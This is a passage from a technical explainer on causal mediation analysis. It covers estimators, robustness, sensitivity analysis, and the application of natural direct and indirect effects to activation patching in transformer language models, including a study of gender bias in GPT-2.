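| Total effect | either pair added together | 0.5 |

If there are covariates, a₀ is the mediator value that the first regression predicts for each person under A = 0, and the analyst averages over people. VanderWeele (2016) gives these formulas in *Mediation Analysis* and points to software that also computes standard errors.

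b₁, the coefficient of A, is the controlled direct effect at M = 0, a value that may not occur in the data. If we first subtract group 0's average mediator value from everyone's, this coefficient becomes the natural direct effect.

Leaving out the interaction is a more serious mistake. In the example, the slope of Y on M is 0.5 in group 0 and 0.1 in group 1, but a regression without b₃ fits one slope to both. If the groups are equally large and the mediator varies equally within each, the common slope is 0.3. The coefficient of A is then 0.5 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.4, which is neither the natural direct effect (0.2) nor the total direct effect (−1). The coefficient also changes with group sizes, to −0.04 with 80 per cent of people in group 1 and −0.76 with 80 per cent in group 0.

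The output of the shorter regression doesn't reveal the error, because the direct and indirect parts still add up to the correct total of 0.5. Comparing two traditional methods doesn't reveal it either. The difference method subtracts the coefficient of A in the regression with the mediator from its coefficient in the regression without it, and the product method multiplies a₁ by b₂. VanderWeele notes that the two always agree in linear regression, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. The analyst should include the interaction, or at least plot Y against M separately for each group to see whether the slopes differ.

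### Predicting the mediator, then the outcome

The formulas above fail when the outcome is yes or no, or when the relationships are curved. Keele, Tingley and colleagues, in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention*, describe a procedure that works with almost any pair of models. For the natural direct effect, it goes as follows:

1. Fit a model of the mediator given group and covariates, and a model of the outcome given group, mediator and covariates.
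2. For each person, draw a mediator value from the first model with A set to 0.
3. Use the second model to predict the person's outcome at that mediator value, once with A = 1 and once with A = 0.
4. Average the differences between the two predictions over people and over many draws.
5. Repeat everything on bootstrap samples, which are samples of the same size drawn from the data with replacement. The middle 95 per cent of the results is the confidence interval.

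Step 2 draws mediator values instead of using their average because the outcome at the average mediator value is generally not the average outcome. For example, if Y = M² and M is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average outcome is 2, but the outcome at the average M is 1.

Keele and colleagues applied the method to 899 JOBS II participants and included an interaction in the outcome models. Negative numbers in the depression column are improvements.

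| Effect of the workshops | Depression score (95% interval) | Probability of employment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | −0.062 (−0.153 to 0.028) | 0.060 (−0.003 to 0.121) |
| Natural direct effect | −0.045 (−0.131 to 0.039) | 0.058 (−0.005 to 0.119) |
| Total indirect effect | −0.017 (−0.041 to 0.004) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.009) |
| Total direct effect | −0.036 (−0.120 to 0.048) | 0.053 (−0.010 to 0.114) |
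| Pure indirect effect | −0.026 (−0.063 to 0.006) | 0.007 (−0.002 to 0.020) |

The two direct effects are close for both outcomes, so it matters little here whose confidence the analyst holds fixed. Keele and colleagues conclude that hardly any of the effect on employment runs through confidence. The narrow interval around the indirect effect supports this, if the assumptions hold. The depression results are less informative because the total effect may be zero. Confidence accounts for 27 or 42 per cent of the estimated total effect, depending on the split.

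The weak point of the method is step 2, which requires a model of the mediator's whole distribution. Benkeser, Díaz and Carone (2021), in *Statistical Learning in Mediation Analysis*, recommend avoiding this with sequential regression. The analyst uses the outcome model to predict each person's outcome under A = 1 at their observed mediator value, regresses those predictions on the covariates in group 0 only, and averages the fitted values over everyone. In Table 1, the arithmetic is the same as before and again gives the crossed mean of 0.61. Sequential regression does not require a model of how climbers choose routes, which makes it especially useful when the mediator is continuous or consists of several variables.

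### Reweighting group 1

A third estimator needs no outcome model. It takes the observed outcomes in group 1 and weights each person by

w = P(M | 0, X) / P(M | 1, X),

where X stands for the covariates. The weight is how common the person's mediator value is in group 0 relative to group 1, among people with the same covariates. In Table 1, climbers in new shoes who took the easy route get a weight of 0.80 / 0.30 = 2.67, and those who took the hard route get 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29. Among 100 visitors in new shoes, 21 succeeded on the easy route and 17.5 on the hard one. The weighted total is 21 × 2.67 + 17.5 × 0.29 = 61, so the method recovers the crossed mean of 0.61. If the groups were not randomised, the analyst also divides each weight by P(1 | X), the probability that a person with those covariates is in group 1.

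Estimating the two mediator distributions is hard when M has many values. Benkeser and colleagues show that Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into an easier prediction problem:

w = [P(A = 0 | M, X) / P(A = 1 | M, X)] × [P(A = 1 | X) / P(A = 0 | X)]

The analyst predicts each person's group twice, once with the mediator as a predictor and once without it. Any method for predicting a yes-or-no variable works. If the climbing wall had 100 visitors in each group, 80 of the 110 people on the easy route would be wearing old shoes. The first factor would be 80 / 30 = 2.67 and the second would be 1.

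### Combining the models

Each of these methods relies on two of the three models, and fails if either is wrong. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, combined them in an estimator that needs any two of the three models to be right, without the analyst having to know which two. Statisticians call such an estimator multiply robust. It comes from the influence function, a formula for how much each observation moves an estimate. For the crossed mean, each person gets a score:

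score = η(X) + [A × w / P(1 | X)] × (Y − μ(X, M)) + [(1 − A) / P(0 | X)] × (μ(X, M) − η(X))

Here μ(X, M) is the predicted outcome in group 1 for someone with covariates X and mediator value M. η(X) is the average of those predictions over the mediator values expected in group 0. The estimate is the average score over the whole sample.

The first term, η(X), is the mediation formula, which the simulation method also computes. The second applies only to people in group 1. It is the difference between their real outcomes and the outcome model's predictions, weighted as in the previous method. The third applies only to people in group 0 and corrects η(X) if the mediator model does not fit their real mediator values. To get the natural direct effect, the analyst subtracts from each score a similar score for group 0's own average, η₀(X) + [(1 − A) / P(0 | X)] × (Y − η₀(X)). Here η₀(X) is the predicted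 outcome in group 0 given the covariates alone.

We can see how the corrections work by deliberately using wrong models for the climbing wall in Table 1. The wrong outcome model predicts a success rate of 0.50 in new shoes on both routes. The wrong mediator model predicts that half of the climbers in old shoes take each route.

| Models | First term | Correction from group 1 | Correction from group 0 | Crossed mean |
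|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.50 | +0.11 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Mediator model wrong | 0.475 | 0 | +0.135 | 0.61 |
| Both wrong | 0.50 | −0.025 | 0 | 0.475 |

Multiple robustness protects against one wrong model, but two wrong models can reverse the sign of the estimate. Here, with both models wrong, the estimated natural direct effect would be 0.475 − 0.52 = −0.045 instead of +0.09.

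Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser tested this in 1,000 simulated samples of 600 people. When they left the interaction between group and mediator out of the outcome model, the two estimators that rely on that model were off by 0.50, and samples of 1,000 people barely reduced the error. The multiply robust estimator was off by 0.004. They also reanalysed the depression scores in JOBS II with all four methods:

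| Method | Models that must be right | Natural direct effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation formula | outcome and mediator | −0.031 | 0.012 |
| Outcome predictions averaged over group 0 | outcome and group | −0.031 | 0.062 |
| Reweighting | mediator and group | +0.028 | 0.047 |
| Multiply robust | any two | −0.041 | 0.022 |

The total effect is about −0.047 in every row, so the methods differ only in how they divide it. The reweighting estimate has the opposite sign from the rest, and Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser suspect this is because they assumed that confidence scores follow a normal distribution. Such a difference is a warning that one of the models is wrong, although the standard errors are large enough for chance to explain some of it. The multiply robust estimate is weak evidence that the workshops reduce depression by some route other than confidence. It is only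 1.9 standard errors from zero, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.083 to +0.002, although Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser call it statistically significant.

### Standard errors and cross-fitting

The standard error of the natural direct effect is the standard deviation of people's scores for that effect, divided by the square root of the sample size. With 100 visitors in each group, the direct effect of 0.09 in Table 1 has a standard error of 0.083, so the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.07 to 0.25. With 1,000 in each group it would run from 0.04 to 0.14. The raw difference is more precise, with a standard error of 0.070 for the smaller sample. About two-thirds of the variance of the direct effect comes from the 30 visitors who chose the easy route in new shoes, because each of them counts 2.67 times.

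Analysts increasingly use machine learning for the three models, since it can find curves and interactions that nobody thought to specify. A flexible method also fits some of the noise in the data it learns from, so its errors on those same people look too small. Cross-fitting avoids this:

1. Split the sample at random into, say, five parts.
2. Fit the models on four parts and use them to compute scores for the people in the fifth.
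3. Repeat until everyone has a score from models that never saw their data.
4. Average the scores and compute the standard error as before.

The estimator tolerates models that learn slowly because its bias depends on products of their errors. If two models are each off by about 10 per cent, the bias is on the order of 1 per cent. The simple mediation formula lacks this protection, and Benkeser and colleagues warn that its confidence intervals are generally valid only with simple regressions.

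*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) points out that cross-fitted intervals can still be too narrow in finite samples. In *MediPFN*, Bo and Hu (2026) measured this problem on simulated data with known effects. They studied the total indirect effect, which depends on the same crossed mean. Accurate 95 per cent intervals would include the true value 95 per cent of the time.

| Method | Coverage, synthetic data | Coverage, real covariates |
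|---|---|---|
| Two linear regressions, no interaction | 78% | 91% |
| Random forests in the mediation formula, with bootstrap | 61% | 77% |
| Random forests in the multiply robust estimator, cross-fitted | 88% | 90% |
| MediPFN | 94% | 95% |

MediPFN takes its predictions from a neural network pretrained on many tables and combines them in the multiply robust estimator. A second network, trained on simulated tables with known effects, predicts the likely size of the estimator's error. This replaces the bootstrap and runs about 59 times faster, but the intervals become too narrow in small samples. With real covariates and 200 rows, coverage was 89 per cent.

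All these standard errors assume that people don't affect one another. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Network Data with Graph Neural Network*, extend the multiply robust estimator to people in a social network, where one person's treatment may change a neighbour's outcome. They learn the models from the network and compute a standard error that allows for dependence between neighbours. In an experiment on crop insurance in rural China, they find that intensive information sessions raised take-up partly by improving knowledge of insurance. Farmers' beliefs about disasters, or about how many others would buy, accounted for almost none of the effect.

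### Thin overlap between mediator distributions

Reweighting works only if group 1 has enough members at the mediator values that are common in group 0. Benkeser and colleagues use the example of a vaccine, with antibody levels as the mediator. If every vaccinated person has far more antibodies than anyone given a placebo, we can't estimate the natural direct effect without extrapolating. If a few vaccinated people have low antibody levels, we can estimate it, but the result depends on those few. The total direct effect instead requires placebo recipients with high antibody levels, so we may be able to estimate one effect from the data but not the other.

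The problem doesn't show up in regression output, because the fitted line continues into the region without data and the standard error can stay small. It is easier to see with reweighting, because a few weights become enormous. A common summary of the weights is the effective sample size, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 visitors in new shoes in Table 1 it is 46, so the reweighted group is about as informative as 46 equally weighted people. A histogram of the mediator in each group is an even simpler check.

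Multiple robustness can break down in practice when overlap is thin. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser simulated samples of 1,000 in which a slightly wrong model of group membership produced probabilities as small as 5.5 × 10⁻³³. The true crossed mean was between 211 and 212, and the average error was:

- 0.03 for the mediation formula,
- about 2.4 million for reweighting,
- about 1,900 for the multiply robust estimator, although two of its three models were right.

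They repaired the estimator by using the weights to fit the outcome and mediator models instead of applying them in the final average, and by keeping the weights within bounds. The average error was then −0.03. Another common remedy is to cut off extreme probabilities, for instance at 0.01 and 0.99. This reduces the standard error but introduces some bias, so results are worth reporting for several cut-offs.

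### Binary outcomes and odds ratios

Researchers usually analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, whose coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios. Odds ratios can change when we add a variable to the model, even if that variable is neither a confounder nor a mediator. Suppose that half of the people in each group have M = 1, so the group doesn't affect the mediator.

| | Risk in group 0 | Risk in group 1 | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
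|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| M = 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 3.4 |

The risk difference is 0.30 throughout, as expected when nothing is mediated. But the odds ratio rises from 3.4 to 4.0 when the mediator is added to the model, so the difference method would give a negative indirect effect. When there is mediation, this rise can offset the fall that mediation would cause, and the coefficient of A may not change at all. VanderWeele explains that the difference method with logistic regression therefore tends to underestimate the indirect effect. A typical sign of this problem is a coefficient that grows or hardly changes when the mediator is added.

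The problem shrinks when the outcome is rare, often defined as below 10 per cent, because odds ratios are then close to risk ratios. If there is also no interaction and the mediator is normally distributed, the direct and indirect odds ratios are approximately exp(b₁) and exp(a₁b₂). For common outcomes, VanderWeele suggests a log-binomial model, which estimates risk ratios. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the logistic model, use it only to predict probabilities, and average those as in the simulation method. Keele and colleagues recommend their procedure for the employment outcome in JOBS II for this reason.

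### An inaccurately measured mediator

Random error in measuring the mediator makes the direct effect look larger than it is. Suppose the group raises the mediator by 3 units, each unit raises the outcome by 0.5, and there is no direct effect. The indirect effect is then 1.5. If only 70 per cent of the measured variation within each group is real, the estimated slope is 0.35 instead of 0.5. The estimated indirect effect is then 1.05, and the remaining 0.45 appears as a direct effect. According to VanderWeele, random errors generally bias the indirect effect towards zero and the direct effect away from it when there is no interaction and either the mediator is binary or the mediator and outcome are both continuous.

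The estimates and standard errors don't show whether an apparent direct effect is real or this artefact. To correct the slope, the analyst needs to know how reliable the measure is, such as from repeated measurements of the same people. In the example, dividing the estimated slope of 0.35 by the reliability of 0.7 restores the true slope of 0.5. The mediator in JOBS II is a questionnaire score for confidence, so some of the apparent direct effect on depression could be an effect of confidence that the questionnaire failed to capture.

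Random error in a continuous outcome doesn't bias either effect, but systematic error can. In *Causal Inference for Preprocessed Outcomes with an Application to Functional Connectivity*, Wang, Nabi and Risk (2026) study whether stimulant medication changes connections between brain regions in autistic children. Medication may change how much a child moves in the scanner, and movement distorts the images. They treat movement as the mediator and estimate the natural direct effect of the medication, holding each child's movement at the level it would have without medication. Researchers often discard scans or children with too much movement, which can remove more than half of the data and leave an unrepresentative group. Wang and colleagues keep all the children, clean the images with machine learning, and work out how accurate the cleaning must be for the multiply robust estimator to remain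 valid.

### When the mediator may be a confounder

Sometimes the order of events is unknown. Ghassami (2026), in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, considers the effect of PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals found in people's blood, on uric acid. Poor kidney function slows the removal of PFAS, which would make kidney function a confounder. But PFAS may damage the kidneys, which would make it a mediator. Data from a survey that measures everything at once can't distinguish the two possibilities.

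If kidney function is a confounder, it carries none of the effect, so the direct effect is the total effect. The analyst takes the gap between exposed and unexposed people at each level of kidney function and averages it over the whole population. If kidney function is a mediator, the natural direct effect is the same gap averaged over the kidney function of the unexposed. Ghassami proves that no single formula is right in both cases, because the same data can come from either. The two answers agree if the gap doesn't depend on kidney function. Otherwise, they differ by at most the range of the gap multiplied by a measure of the distance between the two distributions of kidney function.

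Ghassami proposes reporting the average over the whole population in either case. This average equals the total effect if the variable is a confounder, and an interventional direct effect if it is a mediator. If the groups in Table 2 are equally large, 55 per cent of all climbers took the easy route, so the average is 0.55 × 0.10 − 0.45 × 0.10 = +0.01, which is between the natural direct effect of +0.06 and the total direct effect of −0.04. The drawback is that the average depends on how common the exposure is.

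Using 4,287 adults from an American health survey, Ghassami estimates that high PFAS levels raise uric acid by 0.25 mg/dL (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.45). The natural direct effect, estimated with linear regressions, is 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23). The first estimate uses the whole population's kidney function and the second uses that of the unexposed, but this alone can hardly explain the difference. Only about a tenth of the people count as highly exposed, so the two distributions of kidney function are close. The effect of exposure would have to be roughly 1.5 mg/dL larger at the kidney function of exposed people than at that of comparable unexposed people, which is several times the size of either estimate. Both analyses used an outcome regression with the same terms, but only the first added a weighting correction, which probably accounts for much of the difference. That would suggest a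 poorly fitting regression or unstable weights.

### Sensitivity to hidden confounding

None of these estimators can detect an unmeasured common cause of mediator and outcome, though an implausible result sometimes suggests one. VanderWeele describes a trial in which cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depression and also increased the use of antidepressants. In a regression with both variables, antidepressants appeared to make depression worse, and the direct effect of therapy appeared larger than its total effect. This was probably because the people taking the drugs were those in the most difficult circumstances. Usually there is no such clue, so analysts ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change their conclusion.

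Keele and colleagues express the strength of hidden confounding as ρ, the correlation between the errors of the mediator model and the outcome model. With no hidden confounding, ρ is zero. For depression in JOBS II, the total indirect effect falls to zero at ρ = −0.23. This would require a trait, such as optimism, that raises confidence, lowers depression and explains about 20 per cent of the variance of each. (One sentence in the paper has the trait pushing both in the same direction, but a negative ρ implies opposite directions.) Because the workshops were randomised, hidden confounding of confidence and depression doesn't bias the estimate of the total effect, −0.062. If the indirect effect were zero, the natural direct effect would equal that total. The confidence interval for the indirect effect includes zero at every value of ρ, so sampling error alone casts doubt on the indirect effect.

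Bo and Hu use a simpler bound that does not require linear models. The error in the estimated direct effect is at most G × D. G is the largest difference that the hidden cause makes to outcomes in group 1 at any given mediator value. D is the largest difference between the groups in how common the hidden cause is at any given mediator value. In the climbing wall example with strong and weak climbers, strength changes the success rate on the hard route by 0.40, so G is 0.40. Everyone on the hard route in old shoes is strong, compared with two-thirds of those in new shoes, so D is 1/3 and the bound is 0.13. The estimated direct effect was about −0.07, so the true value could be anywhere from −0.20 to +0.07, which includes the correct answer of zero.

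For ratios, VanderWeele recommends a bias factor:

B = γλ / (γ + λ − 1)

Here, at a given mediator value, γ is the largest risk ratio between the hidden cause and the outcome in group 1, and λ is the largest ratio between the groups in how common any level of the hidden cause is. A hidden cause can inflate the direct risk ratio by at most a factor of B. In Table 1 the direct ratio is 1.17, and γ and λ of about 1.6 each would be enough to explain it away. Reporting these values of γ and λ lets readers judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

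These methods all assume that the group does not affect the hidden cause. That assumption can fail. For example, compressions may affect a patient's heart rhythm. If the group does affect the hidden cause, the analyst needs to use a different sensitivity analysis or estimate a different effect.

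## Measuring a direct effect inside a neural network

Researchers can compute the crossed mean for a neural network, but in studies of people they have to estimate it because nobody can be in both groups at once. A neural network is a long calculation with constants, called weights, that training sets. Anyone who has the weights can start the calculation on an input, change an intermediate result and let the rest continue.

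Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. A neuron is one number in such a list. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP, which processes each token on its own. Finally, the network calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. A component's activation is its value on a particular input.

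In mediation analysis terms, the units are prompts rather than people. A is the input, with 0 for the original text and 1 for an edited version. M is the activation of a chosen component, and Y is a score the researcher calculates from the output.

### The four runs

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, use the prompt "The nurse said that" and replace "nurse" with "man". After the original prompt, the network gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent. After the edited prompt, the figures are 31.5 and 2.4 per cent. As the outcome we can take the logarithm of the ratio of "he" to "she", which equals the difference between the two logits. It is −2.0 for "nurse" and 2.6 for "man". The procedure for one attention head is then:

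1. Run the network on the original prompt, and save the head's activation, M(0). The output gives Y(0).
2. Run it on the edited prompt, and save M(1). The output gives Y(1).
3. Run it on the edited prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with M(0) when the calculation reaches it. The later layers continue from there, and the output gives Y(1, M(0)).
4. Run it on the original prompt with the head's activation overwritten by M(1). The output gives Y(0, M(1)).

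Replacing an activation in this way is activation patching. The first two scores below follow from the probabilities above, and the two patched scores are invented:

| Run | Prompt | Head's activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0) | nurse | its own | −2.0 |
| Y(1) | man | its own | 2.6 |
| Y(1, M(0)) | man | from the "nurse" run | 1.9 |
| Y(0, M(1)) | nurse | from the "man" run | −1.5 |

The natural direct effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0) = 1.9 − (−2.0) = 3.9, out of a total effect of 4.6, so most of the effect of the edit bypasses this head. The total indirect effect is 2.6 − 1.9 = 0.7 and the pure indirect effect is −1.5 − (−2.0) = 0.5. Computing the direct effect takes only the first and third runs. For each pair of prompts, computing it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes one ordinary run on the original prompt and 144 patched runs.

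Many published patching studies already contain the numbers needed to calculate a direct effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues distinguish two patching procedures that use a "clean" input and a "corrupted" version of it. Noising runs the network on the clean input and inserts an activation from the corrupted one, and denoising does the reverse. If we code the corrupted input as 0 and the clean one as 1, noising is the third run and denoising is the fourth. Researchers usually use noising, the more common procedure, to calculate the total indirect effect, Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)). Subtracting Y(0) from Y(1, M(0)) gives the natural direct effect. If a study used only denoising, its results give the total direct effect instead.

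Papers on neural networks also name these effects differently. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the total indirect effect the "natural" indirect effect and the natural direct effect the "pure" direct effect, whereas Vig and colleagues follow Pearl's usage.

### Why no cross-world assumption is needed

For a network, a researcher can compute Y(1, M(0)). Running a network doesn't change its weights, so the second run starts from the same state as the first. In the river-blindness example, only testing the same people twice would have revealed the crossed mean. The four runs do this with prompts instead of people.

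The researcher can also measure the direct effect despite confounding. In a transformer, almost every component in an earlier layer influences both the head's activation and the output, and the edit changes many of these components. In studies of people, the usual formula doesn't work when the group affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. In a network the researcher doesn't need the formula, because the third run overwrites only the head and leaves every earlier component at its value under the edited prompt.

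Only the prompts are sampled. The researcher measures the effect for each prompt, averages the results, and calculates a standard error from their spread. Chat systems usually pick their words at random from the predicted probabilities, but the probabilities are not random, so a score calculated from them needs no repeated sampling.

In a study of people, thin overlap means that few members of group 1 have the mediator values of group 0. Patching a network raises a similar problem, because a patched run always produces an output, even if no real prompt would produce that combination of edited prompt and old activation. The result is still a fact about the network, but we may learn little from it about how the network works on ordinary text.

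### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought this method to language models. Earlier work had mostly trained a simpler model to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical number, from a network's activations. This can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Vig and colleagues instead asked which components carry the effect of a gendered word on the model's prediction of the next word.

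They studied five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. For neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts like the one about the nurse. The edit replaced a stereotypically female profession with "man" and a stereotypically male one with "woman". For attention heads, they used sentences from two existing tests, Winobias and Winogender, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The two possible continuations are "was caring" and "was screaming", and the edit changes "she" to "he".

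The outcome is the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one, and each effect is a proportional change in this ratio. For the nurse prompt, the ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The natural direct effect is the average of Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0) − 1 over prompts. The natural indirect effect, here the pure one, is the average of Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0) − 1 over prompts.

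The average total effect on the profession prompts was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 225.2 in the largest version, compared with 0.12 in the copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. Because the total effect is a proportional measure, prompts with a tiny original ratio weigh heavily in the average. In GPT-2 small, the average was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

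The indirect effect on Winobias was concentrated in a few attention heads in the middle layers. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six that the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so the joint effect combines positive and negative contributions, and a few strong positive heads can match it.

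These results also come from selected prompts. Vig and colleagues dropped prompts with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the remaining prompts with the smallest effects. This left 87 of 160 Winobias prompts for GPT-2 small and raised the total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The findings about the ten heads therefore apply to prompts on which the network is clearly biased.

Patching one neuron at a time had little effect. The separate indirect effects of all neurons in GPT-2 small add up to 4.0, while patching all of them at once gives 112.3. Part of the gap arises because ratios multiply, so many small increases that sum to 4.0 would compound to about e⁴ − 1, or 54. In GPT-2 large, the effects sum to 2.1, which would compound to only 7, but the joint effect is 96.9, so compounding can't be the whole explanation. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another.

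The joint figure of 112.3 is also exactly the total effect, and the direct effect is zero, because every path from the edited word to the output passes through the mediator. The mediator here is all the neurons at the position of the profession word, in every layer, including the list of numbers that first represents the word. The edit changes nothing else in the prompt, so if these neurons keep their "nurse" values, the rest of the network receives exactly what it would have received from "nurse", and Y(1, M(0)) = Y(0).

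The direct effect is also zero if we fix the complete output of any one layer at every token, because the later layers receive nothing else. If the mediator is a single head, the natural direct effect is often close to the total effect, because most of the network lies outside the head. A direct effect of zero or almost 100 per cent of the total may therefore only reflect how much of the network the researcher chose as the mediator.

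When Vig and colleagues patched the attention weights of all heads together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every version of the model except the smallest. These weights were the mediator, and they determine how much each token takes from the others. The direct effect comes mostly from the changed word itself, since "he" may make "was caring" less likely whatever the sentence says about nurses.

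The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, both for single heads and for all of them together. With the pure indirect effect, this requires that changing the head's activation have the same effect under both prompts. Vig and colleagues compared the two versions of the indirect effect for every head and prompt. A fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of zero, and an R² of 0.78, so the condition holds on average, with some scatter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the mild edit. Changing "she" to "he" shifts the activations only a little, which limits interaction between the head and the rest of the network.

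Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, pointed out the problem with the pure indirect effect and used the total indirect effect instead. They also replaced proportional changes with logarithms of ratios. The direct and indirect ratios multiply to the total ratio, as they did for the climbing wall, so their logarithms add up exactly. Their task contrasted "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, with "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which doesn't imply that Mia pushed one alone. Y was the odds that the network rejects the inference. In one network, changing the verb phrase raised the log odds by 0.86 on average, and a single neuron accounted for 0.67 of that 0.86. The natural direct effect with that neuron held fixed is therefore about 0.18. The edit multiplies the odds by 2.4, but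 only by 1.2 if this neuron keeps its old value at every token.

### Two meanings of "direct effect"

Researchers who study networks also use "direct effect" for something else, namely a component's own contribution straight to the output. This meaning comes from the structure of transformers. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the network calculates the logits from the final total. The logit of a token y is therefore a sum over components c:

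logit(y) = (1/s) × Σ꜀ (o꜀ · r_y)

Here o꜀ is the vector component c adds at the last token, r_y is the vector of weights the network uses to score y, the dot is a dot product, and s is a scaling factor. Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution. This method is called direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses it and also splits each head's term by the token the head took its information from. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that the terms approximate a direct effect in the causal sense if s is held constant.

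Both meanings fit the definition of the natural direct effect, with different variables in the roles of A and M:

| | Direct effect that bypasses a component | Direct effect of a component |
|---|---|---|
| What changes (A) | the input | the component's output |
| What stays fixed (M) | the component's activation | all later components |
| What remains | every route around the component | the component's own route to the output |
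| Sign of an important component | a value far from the total effect | a large value |

Suppose that a head in an early layer detects the gender of a word and a later head uses this to raise the logit of "he". The edit raises our score by 4.6, but by only 1.6 if the early head keeps its original activation. The natural direct effect with the early head as the mediator is therefore 1.6. The early head adds nothing directly to the logits of "he" or "she", so its direct effect is 0. It is still important, because 3.0 of the 4.6 points pass through it.

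In intermediate cases, only some later components stay fixed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compare two ways of patching a component that feeds a later one. Letting the later component recompute its output from the changed input is, they suggest, like measuring a total effect, and clamping it at its original value is like measuring a controlled direct effect. For a single prompt, the controlled and natural direct effects are the same, because the clamped value is the one the component would have had without the patch. They can differ only in averages over prompts, where a natural effect lets the fixed value vary from prompt to prompt.

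Removing a component measures its total effect, including its effect through later components. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), the change in the logit equals the change in the component's direct effect if no later component depends on it. Otherwise the two can differ, for instance because later components compensate for the removal.

Activation patching and direct logit attribution can both mislead. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the heads that settle a conflict between contradictory examples in a prompt. The study avoids activation patching because replacing the activations of the heads that detect the conflict with those from a conflict-free prompt removes the conflict, so these heads would look as if they settled it. Direct logit attribution avoids this false positive but favours late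 components, since early ones mostly affect the output through other components. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which examines 50 small networks that predict a property of elliptic curves, the second layer's MLP contributes 3.2 times as much to the logits as the first layer's. This is a fair comparison of their direct effects, but it leaves out whatever the first MLP does through the second layer.

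### Choosing the inputs and the score

The researcher has to choose which counterfactuals to run, because the pair of inputs defines the effect. When Vig and colleagues changed the profession to "person" and scored the pronoun "they", the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 7.5 instead of 112.3. A good pair differs only in the property of interest. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The key" and "The keys", where the score is the probability of "is" minus that of "are". Patching between these two prompts picks out components that respond to grammatical number, but not components that the task needs equally for both.

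The choice of score matters as much. The six networks that Ban and colleagues tested accepted nearly every inference, including the doubtful ones about pushing a rock. If the outcome had been the final answer, the edit would have had almost no effect, leaving almost nothing to divide into direct and indirect parts. With log odds as the outcome, the total effect was clearly positive in five of the six networks.

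Some researchers rescale the score so that the corrupted run is 0 and the clean run is 1. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* does this for denoising. With the corrupted input coded as 0, the result is the pure indirect effect as a share of the total effect. Subtracting it from 1 gives the total direct effect's share, which differs from the natural direct effect's share unless the pure indirect and natural direct effects add up to the total effect.

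### Choosing the replacement activation

The natural direct effect requires one particular replacement, the activation that the component has on the original version of the same prompt. Researchers often use something else, and this changes the effect they measure:

| Replacement | Corresponding direct effect |
|---|---|
| activation from the paired prompt | natural |
| activation from a randomly chosen reference prompt | interventional |
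| average activation over many prompts | controlled, at the average |
| zero | controlled, at zero |

With the paired prompt, Y(0, M(0)) is the same as the ordinary run Y(0), so the direct effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0). With any other replacement activation m, the direct effect is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), so the researcher must also patch the original prompt. Comparing Y(1, m) with Y(1) shows only how much the network relies on the component's usual activation.

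Zero is the simplest replacement value but the hardest to defend. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and repeats its main experiments with averages. An average can also be unnatural. If a head's activation is +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, the average is 0, which neither kind of noun produces. An activation taken from a randomly chosen prompt is one that really occurs, but it may have nothing to do with the rest of the current prompt. Another option is to add random noise to the component's own activation, but Mueller and colleagues consider the results harder to interpret causally because the noise doesn't correspond to any meaningful contrast.

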